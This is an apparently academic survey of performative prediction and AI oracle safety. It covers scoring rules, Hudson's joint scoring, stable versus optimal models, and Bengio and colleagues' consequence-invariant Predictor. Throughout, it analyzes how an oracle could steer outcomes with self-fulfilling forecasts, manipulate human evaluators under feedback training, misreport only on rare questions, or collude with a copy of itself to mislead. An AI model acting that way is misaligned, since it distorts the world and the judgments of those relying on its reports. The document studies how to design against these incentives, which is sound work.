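For two outcomes, the error of an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p), so a rule with a small ratio of slope to curvature keeps reports close to the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove Theorem 5 with exponential rules, whose slope is e^(Kp) and whose ratio is therefore 1/K at every forecast. In the worked case with K = 30, the optimal report is 0.614 for an event of probability 0.604. Theorem 5 shows that for two outcomes and any known limit on the reaction, some scoring rule makes the error arbitrarily small.

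Such rules attach very different stakes to different forecasts. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the curvature, which for K = 30 is more than three million times as large at p = ¾ as at p = ¼. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and that a model trained this way might predict much worse near one half. Theorem 6 shows that every proper rule with a tight error guarantee has this defect, because the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For a reaction strength of 0.3 and an error below 0.001, their formula requires the stakes at forecasts of ¼ and ¾ to differ by a factor of at least about 23,000.

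Under an exponential rule, the forecaster also prefers some self-consistent forecasts to others. The rule's G always increases with p, so in the bank-run example the forecaster would prefer a forecast of 90% to one of 10%.

With three or more outcomes, even this imperfect repair is impossible. Theorem 7 shows that for any reaction strength, some error remains whatever proper rule one chooses, and that for weak reactions this error grows at least in proportion to L_f. A geometric argument for smooth rules helps explain why. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a function on that triangle with contour lines. If G's curvature were large compared with its slope in every direction, each contour line would bend so sharply that it closed into a tiny loop. But contour lines far from G's lowest point have to enclose that point, so they cannot all be tiny. With two outcomes, forecasts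 lie on a line and this difficulty doesn't arise.

### Scoring several forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. Its expected squared loss is 0.13, compared with about 0.41 for a forecast just above 70%. The accuracy-maximizing forecast therefore leads to the highest mortality. Hudson proposes to remove the reward for steering outcomes in this way by scoring forecasters relative to one another.

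The hospital could instead ask for a separate forecast for each course of action and then choose between them. The forecasts would no longer affect the outcome of a given action, but they could still affect which action the hospital takes. Honest forecasts of mortality would be 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so the hospital would provide the care and the forecaster's expected loss would be 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that more than 90% of patients die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it. The false forecast is then never tested, and the honest forecast of 90% has an expected loss of only 0.09.

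Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule solves this for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson discusses two earlier ways to avoid this result. The decision-maker can choose at random among all actions, including terrible ones, or can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, which requires fully specifying what the decision-maker values.

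In Hudson's scheme, each forecaster's score is its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If an action makes the outcome more predictable, everyone's proper score rises and the differences stay the same. The hospital judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for it. If two forecasters both claim 90% mortality without extra care and 95% with it, each scores zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20% with care, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.16 against the other's 0.72. Understating mortality also fails. If both claim that withholding care leads to 10% mortality, either can report the true 90% and win without changing the hospital's choice. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would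 prefer if it knew the truth, which only zero-sum scoring of this kind achieves.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that all forecasters know the true probabilities for every action and that each treats the others' reports as given. Two copies of one model might violate the second assumption, since they could mislead in the same way and still score zero each, as they would if both were honest. The scheme also requires that forecasts affect outcomes only through a decision-maker's choice of action, which is not the case when depositors read forecasts in a newspaper.

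Honesty is strictly better only for the action the decision-maker takes. For other actions, honest and somewhat dishonest reports can score the same. Hudson can make honesty strictly better for every action by having the decision-maker choose an action on which the forecasters disagree. But if their reports contain even slight errors, this rule makes the choice essentially random. In another version, the decision-maker averages the reports. This version tolerates small errors but is proved only for two forecasters, because with three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

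### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

The corresponding result for models with many parameters comes from Perdomo and colleagues. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the data, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the data that the stable model produces, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d². But when each model is evaluated on the data it produces, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. Moving from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least (γ/2)d². The data move by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_zεd. So (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

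In the worked case, L_z = 1, γ = 2 and ε = 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 and the actual distance is 0.075. Retraining therefore seems to be a reasonable way to approximately minimize performative risk in this case, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can be too loose to be informative, and that a unique stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

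Their example uses the loss −βzθ + (γ/2)θ² and the outcome z = εθ. For a single parameter this is the loss from the example in which retraining alternated, with the sign of one term reversed. The best model for the data that θ produces is now ρθ, with ρ = εβ/γ, so retraining shrinks θ steadily towards zero if ρ is below 1. But the performative risk is (γ/2)(1 − 2ρ)θ². If ρ is above one half, this is negative everywhere except at zero, where it has its maximum. With γ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and θ between −1 and 1, retraining proceeds as follows:

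| Model | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | −0.192 |
| Round 1 | 0.64 | −0.123 |
| Round 2 | 0.512 | −0.079 |
| Stable | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 or −1 | −0.300 |

Each round of retraining improves the fit to the latest data and makes the performative risk worse. If θ can range from −R to R, the gap in performative risk between the stable and the optimal model is 0.3R², which grows without limit as R increases. The distance bound does not limit this gap because L_z also grows with R. The bound here is 1.6R, although no permitted model is further than R from the stable one.

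Miller and colleagues prove that ρ = ½ is a general threshold. If ρ is at most ½ and the distribution map meets a further condition, performative risk is convex, so standard methods can find its minimum. A two-outcome forecast with a linear reaction meets this condition. For squared loss, the threshold is a reaction slope of ½, above which the optimal report in the worked case jumped to certainty. Between ρ = ½ and ρ = 1, retraining always converges, but possibly to the worst model available.

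Unlike a measure of forecast error, the loss in that example can fall without limit as R grows. Perdomo gives an example with squared error. It uses the event from the earlier example of randomizing, whose probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a value just above it passes Perdomo's accuracy tests with an error as small as desired, so the randomized forecast is also as close to stable as desired. Its performative risk is about ¼, the highest possible in this example. Forecasts of 0 and 1 give the event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 respectively, and each has a risk of only 0.01.

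### Two views of the optimum

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the data as well as forecast accurately. Much of the machine-learning literature shares this preference for the optimum. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call the optimum "typically more desirable" because it has the lowest risk, and describe the stable point as easier to find. On this view, stability is mainly an approximation to the optimum. Miller and colleagues propose that learners estimate how people respond to different models, then choose the model that does best under that estimate. But in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo value stability in its own right, because it prevents runaway feedback loops.

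Oesterheld and colleagues regard any incentive for an oracle to do something other than predict honestly as a problem, even if its forecasts remain roughly accurate. On this view, designers should prevent an oracle from modeling people's responses in order to pick the best-scoring answer. They acknowledge that this is a simple notion of safety. Honest forecasts can still be harmful, and ideally an oracle would not consider how to influence the world at all.

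The two groups accept the same theorems but differ about what the loss represents. Steering can serve people's aims only if the loss expresses them, and a score for accuracy does not. If the loss measures something that people want to reduce, such as deaths, the optimal model reduces it as far as possible. Perdomo himself notes that designers can choose a loss that favours a particular outcome as well as a close match between forecast and outcome. If the loss measures only forecast error, as in his example, it can be equally low whether the event almost always happens or almost never does. Schools that forecast graduation to help struggling students want to influence the outcome. But if a higher forecast makes graduation more likely, a forecaster rewarded for squared accuracy would understate the chances of a student who is less than 50% likely to graduate, because the lower forecast would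 make failure more likely and so easier to predict.

### Performative power

How much a forecaster gains by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this for firms such as video platforms. A firm's performative power, P, is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by deploying a different model:

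P = the maximum over models f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, such as hours spent watching a type of video, z_f(u) is what that data would be under model f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance.

A platform can lower its prediction loss by learning viewers' present tastes. It can also reward video makers for consistency, so that the popularity of their videos becomes easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to viewers. Hardt and colleagues show that the benefit of steering has a ceiling. Let θ_SL be the best model for the data that any earlier model produced. Then

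PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP.

The proof uses the fact that a firm with little power faces nearly the same data whichever model it deploys. A firm with no power cannot do better than ordinary supervised learning on current data. The ceiling on the gain can be far above the actual gain. In the worked case, a forecaster at the stable point of 0.6 could move the event's probability by at most 0.18, down to 0.42. If forecasts change as few individual outcomes as possible, the ceiling is therefore 0.72. The actual reduction in squared loss is 0.00225.

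Competition can weaken the incentive to steer. Hardt and colleagues consider C firms with the same loss, where each person uses one firm at random, so each firm can affect only 1/C of the population. As C grows, a symmetric equilibrium between firms that all minimize their own performative risk approaches a stable point of the market that a monopolist would face. In the worked case, this set-up gives a report of 0.675 for one firm, 0.627 for each of two firms and 0.604 for each of ten, compared with an honest report of 0.6. The firms resemble sellers in a competitive market who take the price as given. If they collude, they regain the monopolist's power and all choose its optimal model.

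The calculation assumes that users divide evenly and do not change firms in response to the forecasts. In a different model, where people always choose the better offer and change their features to win a favourable decision, two firms are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero at a symmetric equilibrium. A monopolist's power depends on how much more people value its service than the alternatives, and is greatest when it can tailor decisions to each person. A widely trusted oracle that answers each user individually and has no serious rival would meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, in which traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point.

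## Why retraining gives no incentive to steer, and when that fails

Competition between forecasters weakens the reward for steering, but a single widely trusted oracle has no competitors. Repeated retraining removes the reward even then, because each round scores candidate models on records that already exist, which no candidate can change. Several common ways of training and choosing models bring the reward back by making the score depend on what happens after deployment.

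### Two parts of the slope

Write L(φ, θ) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. Performative risk is L(θ, θ), where the same model appears in both places. The earlier split of performative risk into learning and steering carries over to its slope, which is the sum of two terms:

learning term = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)]

steering term = E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p_θ(Z)]

Here Z is drawn from D(θ), p_θ(z) is the probability of example z under D(θ), and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The learning term measures how the loss on the present data changes as the model changes. The steering term weights the loss on each example by how quickly that example becomes more or less common as the model changes.

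A bank that retrains gets the learning term by averaging the slope of the loss over its records. To compute the steering term, it would also need to know how p_θ changes with θ, which it cannot learn from records produced by a single model. In code, a stop-gradient instruction treats a quantity as a constant when slopes are calculated. Retraining has the same effect without the instruction, because the records are already fixed numbers when the bank fits its next model.

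In the biased-coin example, L(φ, θ) = 0.25 − 2θ(0.2 + 0.2φ) + θ², so the learning term is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the steering term is −0.4θ.

| θ | Learning term | Steering term | Slope of performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| 0.2 | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.160 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

At the stable point, raising θ by 0.01 would lower performative risk by about 0.001. Retraining does not make this change, because it would raise the loss on the present records by 0.0001. At the optimal point the two terms cancel, but retraining uses only the learning term. That term is positive there, so retraining moves θ back down towards 0.25.

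Abram Demski's post *Partial Agency* describes the same structure in game theory. A player's strategy affects their payoff directly and also through the other players, who know the strategy and respond to it. The condition for a Nash equilibrium includes only the direct effect. A stable model meets the corresponding condition, with the population in place of the other players.

Retraining doesn't penalize steering either. Two models can have the same loss on the records even if one would change people's behaviour far more after deployment. A large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the records about equally well, and the starting point and the order of the examples affect which one training produces.

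### Where the chain of arrows breaks

The diagrams used earlier to define control incentives give a quick way to check a training set-up. The earlier paper *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader notion, the intervention incentive. A system has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could get higher expected utility by choosing how that variable behaves as well as making its own decision. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the variable to a utility after removing any observations that could not improve the decision.

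Their running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximize a user's fitness. It cannot observe the user's physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a tracker instead. Better tracker software would make the count more accurate and so improve the recommendation, which gives the system an intervention incentive on the software. But no calorie recommendation changes the software. The later definition, which *Agent Incentives* calls an instrumental control incentive, also requires a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable, so it excludes the software.

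For a question-answering system, the chain that matters is

answer → world → score.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a system scored on whether its answer turned out to be correct has an incentive to influence the world, for example by forecasting a bankruptcy that investors then bring about. Removing either the arrow from answer to world or the arrow from world to score removes this control incentive. One proposal removes the first arrow by training only on answers nobody reads. The system would still gain if the world changed in its favour, so the intervention incentive remains, but the scored answers cannot change the world.

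Retraining leaves people free to read every answer and removes the other arrow. Over two rounds, the diagram is

old model → old records → score of new model ← new model → new records → score of next model.

The new model directly affects its own score and also affects the new records, but those records don't affect that score.

| Set-up | Answer affects the world | That effect reaches the answer's score | Control incentive |
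|---|---|---|---|
| Score depends on what happens after people read the answer | yes | yes | possible |
| People read the answer, and its score is always zero | yes | no | none |
| Score depends on events, but nobody reads the answer | no | no | none |
| Retraining on records collected earlier | yes | no | none |

This analysis treats the training step as the decision-maker and its objective as the utility, so it identifies what training rewards, which may differ from what a trained network ends up computing. It also depends on the diagram having no missing arrows. Everitt and colleagues mention that a particular sequence of moves makes the *Super Mario* game environment run arbitrary code, an effect that a designer's diagram would probably omit. Rubi and Johannes describe a missing arrow for an oracle that learns only from hidden answers. Its operators will probably want the answer, so they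 will reword the question, ask it again, and read the reply. The hidden answer is then scored in a world that a nearly identical answer has already changed.

### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues make the missing arrow a design rule. Their Predictor is a network that assigns probabilities to natural-language statements and learns from a fixed dataset, Dₙ, of n records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of initial beliefs, the prior, on those records. The training objective reaches zero only if the Predictor's answers equal Pₙ on every query, so the prior and the records determine which Predictor is best before anyone deploys one.

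Requirement 3.36 of the paper bans rewarding or penalizing the downstream effects of a Predictor's answers in the objective, in the rule for updating the model, or in the rule for choosing among checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). The ban covers effects that developers only forecast or hope for, as well as those they observe, so it is stricter than a ban on learning from live results. For example, it forbids a training penalty on Predictors whose answers seem likely to cause harm, even if the penalty is well-intentioned. Instead, a separate program, the Scaffold, checks for harm and decides what to release. Its Guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to withhold risky answers.

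The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its answers. Requirement 3.28 therefore treats a published answer as an intervention, written do(·) in causal inference. Suppose somebody asks how likely a bank run is, given a published forecast of 60%. If the forecast came from a well-informed source, it would be evidence that the bank was already weak. Under do(forecast = 60%), the Predictor treats the number as set from outside, so it can change the Predictor's view of what depositors will do next but not its view of the bank's past. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset, so that the Predictor can learn the difference.

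The rule governs only the training signal, so the design needs further assumptions about other possible sources of goals in the Predictor. Most of the dataset records that a named source made a claim, rather than the claim itself, so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. The causal laws that govern the effects of its answers must also have operated in the past, because otherwise the records would contain no evidence about those effects. The design also assumes that nobody engineered the prior or the data to make the resulting posterior push the world in some direction. The Predictor does not start from an existing language model, so the argument does not cover today's chatbots.

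A second, formal version of the rule uses symmetry. It applies to every relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant in this sense if, for every such relabelling, a training step is as likely to lead from one Predictor to another as from the relabelled version of the first to the relabelled version of the second. A procedure that favoured one future over an equally probable one would fail this test, because swapping the two futures would change its behaviour.

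Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves one step left or right at each moment. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step goes right, and the true probability equals the published one as long as it lies between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is correct, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. A forecaster could publish ¾ whenever the point is to the left of position 5 and ¼ whenever it is to the right, and so drive the point to 5 while staying calibrated.

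Symmetry rules out the forecaster aiming for 5. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant Predictor must give a right step from −2 the same probability as a left step from 2. That forecaster gives a right step a probability of ¾ in both places, so it gives a left step from 2 only ¼. But a forecaster that drives the point towards 0 gives a right step a probability of ¾ at −2 and ¼ at 2, which satisfies the symmetry condition. The paper acknowledges this gap and adds that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, but it does not analyze this dependence. It also leaves open exactly how the formal version relates to Requirement 3.36, arguing only that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes would violate both.

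### A sequence of runs is still a loop

Requirement 3.36 applies to one training run, during which the dataset does not change. According to Remark 3.31, people who later observe the consequences of the Predictor's answers may add those consequences to the dataset for a later run, as ordinary records. No run then rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and the sequence of runs is repeated retraining on all the records collected so far.

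Pooling data from all rounds changes little in the bank example. Suppose the bank starts from θ = 0, collects the same number of records in every round, and fits each new model to all the records so far. Successive runs give 0.2, 0.22, 0.228 and 0.2324, which approach the stable value of 0.25 more slowly than they would if each run used only the latest batch. The default rate in the riskier group still rises towards 0.75, although no run rewarded raising it.

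A Predictor that treats its published answers as interventions could do better than the bank's model. Its records can include which forecast people saw, so it can learn how they respond to different forecasts, whereas the bank's model learns only an average. The Scaffold could then look for a self-consistent forecast directly, without many rounds of deployment, and if there are several, choose one by explicit criteria. The published forecast would still influence the outcome.

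The paper's introduction excludes any loop in which deployment outcomes "shape the selection of future Predictors". Outcomes added to the dataset do shape the next Predictor, but there is a good case that using them as evidence doesn't count as selection. A record that defaults rose after a high forecast changes what the next Predictor estimates, without giving any Predictor a better score for having caused defaults. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current Predictor would gain nothing by manipulating the records of a future run, because its own run uses a fixed dataset.

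The weaker assumption is that the data are neutral. After several runs, earlier answers have helped determine what people investigated, published and measured, and therefore which records exist. This matters even if nobody engineered it. The paper's analysis excludes deliberate manipulation of the data, and its theorems do not cover this kind of gradual drift.

### What the safety bound covers

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers first choose a harmful event H. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of an event with probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)).) The bound is

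P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, the proof sorts Predictors into bands with similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialization, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

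Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect C_bad to be small, although it does not appear in this calculation. Training without a signal about consequences could favour dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations. According to the paper, neither constant can be computed in practice.

The bound holds at every step of a run, so it also covers runs that stop early. But it applies to only one Predictor, and it defines danger using the posterior Pₙ for one dataset. Each new run has its own posterior, so the set of dangerous Predictors and the constants in the bound also change. For ten runs, the chance that at least one produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the sum of the ten bounds. This sum doesn't account for changes that accurate answers cause in the world between runs.

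The theorem also leaves out harm from the posterior itself. It limits departures from Pₙ, so the paper must separately assume that a system answering exactly according to Pₙ would be safe behind the Guardrail. The Guardrail examines one answer at a time, so many small effects can pass it. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues state that designers must check or assume that the whole series of answers is safe.

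The coin is a simple case in which only the Guardrail gives protection. Suppose that the harmful event is a default by an applicant in the riskier group, and that without a forecast the bank would keep its initial rates. Publishing the stable forecast raises the probability of default from 0.70 to 0.75, an increase of 0.25 in log-odds. A Guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would withhold the forecast, and one with a threshold of 0.3 would release it. Consequence-invariant training makes no difference because the forecast is honest.

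### Choosing models by their live accuracy

The most ordinary way to bring the incentive back is to test models on real users and keep the one that performs best. Suppose the bank has two candidates, the stable model with θ = 0.25 and the optimal model with θ = 0.333. On records collected under the stable model, the stable model has the lower loss. If the bank instead deploys each model to its own group of applicants, the optimal model has the lower loss, 0.1833 compared with 0.1875. With about 29,000 applicants in each group, this difference is twice its standard error, so a large lender could detect it. Choosing between the finished models this way rewards steering, even though no individual training step did. Krueger and colleagues showed in simulations that an outer loop of this kind can bring the incentive back.

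The result depends on each model having its own population. If both forecasts concerned the same event and people responded to their average, the event would have a probability of 0.758. The stable model's forecast of 0.75 would be closer to this than the optimal model's 0.833, so the comparison would favour the honest forecast. Hudson's scheme of scoring forecasters against each other relies on a similar effect.

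Bengio and colleagues forbid the practice and require developers to choose among checkpoints using only measurements on the fixed dataset. Developers therefore miss errors that live tests would reveal. The rule is also easier to enforce within a training run than between runs. If a company abandons designs whose deployed forecasts look inaccurate and builds on those that look accurate, it selects for deployed accuracy even when every training run obeys Requirement 3.36.

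### Objectives that cover several rounds

In the two-round diagram, the chain from the new model through the new records ends at the next model's score. If one objective includes both models' scores, the chain connects the new model to that objective, and the incentive to steer returns.

Suppose the bank is at the stable model, θ = 0.25, and chooses its next model to minimize the sum of that model's loss on current records and the loss of the following model, which will be fitted to the records this choice produces. The best choice is θ = 0.302. Compared with staying at 0.25, it raises the loss in the current round from 0.1875 to 0.1902 but lowers the loss in the next from 0.1875 to 0.1822, because the higher forecasts make borrowers' behaviour more predictable.

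The remedy is to score each round separately, which AI safety researchers call myopic training. Rubi and Johannes point out that a myopic objective does not guarantee a myopic model. If no answer in the training data affected later questions, a model that tries to maximize its total accuracy over all future questions would fit the data as well as a myopic model. After deployment, it would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, while a model that tries to minimize its total error would gain from receiving no more questions. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces myopic models by default, but they know of no way to verify this or make it more likely.

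### Slopes that pass through people's reactions

Some developers add the steering term on purpose, for example with the method of Miller and colleagues, which uses an estimate of how people respond to different models. That method rewards an oracle for steering if the oracle is scored on accuracy.

The steering term can also enter by mistake, without any deployment. A Predictor that learns to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts contains a simulation of people's reactions. Suppose that training on the coin example computes the simulated probability of default as 0.7 + 0.2θ and compares it with the forecast 0.5 + θ. If the program holds the simulated probability constant when it computes slopes, training settles at the performatively stable point, θ = 0.25. If the instruction to hold it constant is missing, the slopes also include the effect of θ on the simulated probability,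 and training settles at the performatively optimal point, θ = 0.333.

Under Requirement 3.28, therefore, no signal may flow back through the deployed prediction when it appears in such calculations. Bengio and colleagues also sketch a two-part objective. The first part trains the Predictor's explanations of past records on those records alone. The second trains its forecasts of future consequences while holding those explanations constant, so that forecast errors cannot change what the Predictor infers about the past. The researchers have not yet shown that this objective meets the formal symmetry condition.

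### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs, and training makes the higher-reward ones more frequent. Nobody needs to calculate the steering term, because the reward already includes the output's effect on the world. If the bank tried θ = 0.25 on some applicants and θ = 0.26 on others, and rewarded accuracy on each group's repayments, the larger value would get a slightly higher reward, and training would gradually raise θ to 0.333.

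A reward for accuracy can give a forecasting system an incentive to control the outcome, depending on when the system answers. If the outcome was already settled, the answer cannot have changed it, so the reward creates no such incentive. If users read the forecast before the event, the forecast can change the outcome and therefore the reward, so the same reward formula does create a control incentive.

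Asking only about the past does not remove the incentive to steer if the reward comes from human approval. Bengio and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. The evaluator's opinion then takes the place of the world in the diagram, so the system has a control incentive on that opinion.

They propose keeping all such training away from the Predictor. If a system has to search databases or run experiments, the Scaffold directs the work and passes the results to the Predictor as information. For a component that learns which tools to use, success must mean a better fit to the training objective, never a preferred effect on the world. They acknowledge that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would restore the selection pressure the design is meant to exclude.

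### Models that anticipate their own effect

Each of the failures so far involves a training signal that a careful developer could remove. A harder objection is that a model trained on clean data could still take its own influence into account.

Rubi and Johannes note that historical records contain no case in which the new oracle's answers affected anything, so two policies fit the records equally well. The first reports the model's estimated probabilities. The second reports whatever would earn the highest expected score, given how people will respond to the report. Their answers can differ after release. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be self-consistent, the second policy chooses 80%, because its expected logarithmic score is −0.50, compared with −0.61 for 30%. The first policy does not favor either forecast.

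One argument for expecting the reporting policy rather than the score-maximizing one is that it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate probabilities, but maximizing the score takes an extra calculation that never improved the result during training, so a learning process that favours simple solutions should leave it out.

Developers might try to prevent steering by never letting a model's outputs influence its training data. A sufficiently capable model could probably still work out from general knowledge that forecasts can fulfil themselves, even if it never saw an example, and Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to know this. But knowing that a forecast would be self-fulfilling is different from choosing it for that reason, and training on data the model hasn't influenced neither rewards nor penalizes that choice.

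Retraining on records collected after deployment does penalize some kinds of steering. A model that overstated defaults on the bank's records, as the optimal model does, would have a higher loss there, and retraining would correct it. The same correction applies to what Rubi and Johannes call an acausal oracle, which treats its own answer as evidence of what similar models answer. Near a stable point, the old and new models are almost identical, so such an oracle might treat the old records as though its present choice had shaped them. In the coin example it would choose 0.333, which would raise its loss on the fixed records. A model that can tell old records from live questions avoids this correction, because it can answer honestly on the records and steer only when its answer will have an effect.

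Bengio and colleagues reply that dangerous Predictors are rare. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

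The disagreement is about whether the errors are independent. A network that had learned one general rule, such as "give the answer with the highest expected score", would make thousands of coordinated errors, and the rarity of the rule could be very different from the rarity of the errors taken one by one. The paper notes that its estimate of rarity could break down if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

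In this design, the Predictor reports how likely the event would be under each possible published forecast, and the Scaffold chooses a self-consistent one. To steer, the Predictor would have to misreport those probabilities, which would raise its loss as long as training includes enough questions of this kind, as the paper requires. This removes the simplest form of the score-maximizing policy, because no single report both states a probability and picks an outcome. A Predictor could still misreport only on rare questions, with almost no increase in loss. The paper proposes training many Predictors and searching among those with similar loss for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

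## How much influence remains, and which self-consistent answer is reached

A forecaster that is not rewarded for steering people can still influence them greatly, depending on how strongly they react to its forecasts. When several forecasts are self-consistent, something other than accuracy determines which one the forecaster reaches.

### How retraining amplifies influence

Suppose a video platform predicts what share of visitors will watch a video and gives videos with higher predictions a more prominent place. Let the actual share that follows a prediction p be

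b + s·p,

where b is the share that would watch without any promotion and s is the strength of the platform's influence. Each round of retraining replaces p with b + s·p. With b = 0.2 and s = 0.6, a first prediction of 0 leads to 0.2, 0.32, 0.392, 0.435 and so on, and the sequence approaches 0.5.

The first round adds b to the prediction. The resulting prominence adds s·b in the next round, the response to that addition adds s²·b, and so on. The total b + sb + s²b + … equals b/(1 − s) when s lies between −1 and 1. For s = 0.6 the total is 2.5b, so half of all visitors end up watching a video that a fifth would have watched unprompted. A video with b = 0.1 ends at 0.25, so the gap between the two videos grows from 10 percentage points to 25. No round rewarded a model for enlarging an audience, and the final predictions are exactly right. The convergence theorem covers this case, but it guarantees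 only that retraining converges, not that the limit is near b.

| Influence s | Final prediction | Rounds to come within 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.625 × b | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 × b | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 × b | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 × b | 44 |
| 1 or more | does not settle | – |

The biased coin had an influence of 0.2, which is why retraining moved the riskier group's default rate from 0.20 to 0.25 above one half. When people work against a forecast, s is negative and retraining settles below the baseline. If a road would jam on 80% of days when nobody expected a jam, and s is −0.6, retraining settles on a forecast of 50%.

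Strong amplification is hard to notice in any single round. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.9, the first useful prediction, 0.05, raises the audience by 0.045, which a platform might dismiss as minor. After many rounds the audience approaches 0.5, of which 0.45 is the platform's effect. An experiment that compared this first prediction with no prediction would understate the total effect tenfold, and no round of retraining would change the prediction by more than 0.05.

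When s = 1, the prediction rises by b each round, and when s > 1, the steps grow. A share or probability cannot exceed 1, so a reaction this strong has to weaken somewhere. A reaction curve that is steep in the middle and flatter towards the ends can cross the diagonal three times, and each crossing is a self-consistent forecast.

### Three self-consistent forecasts of a bank run

The bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has this shape. After the newspaper's AI forecasts a run with probability p, the run happens with probability

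f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Runs are less frequent than forecast when the forecast is between 0.1 and 0.6, and more frequent when it is between 0.6 and 0.9.

A single bank either suffers a run or does not, so suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and retrains on the share that suffered one. The formula then gives the following forecasts for two different starting points:

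| Round | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Close to a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so both attract. It is 1.225 at 0.6, so that point repels. The basin of an attracting point is the set of starting forecasts from which retraining converges to it, and 0.6 is the border between the two basins here. Starting forecasts of 0.59 and 0.61 therefore lead to run probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

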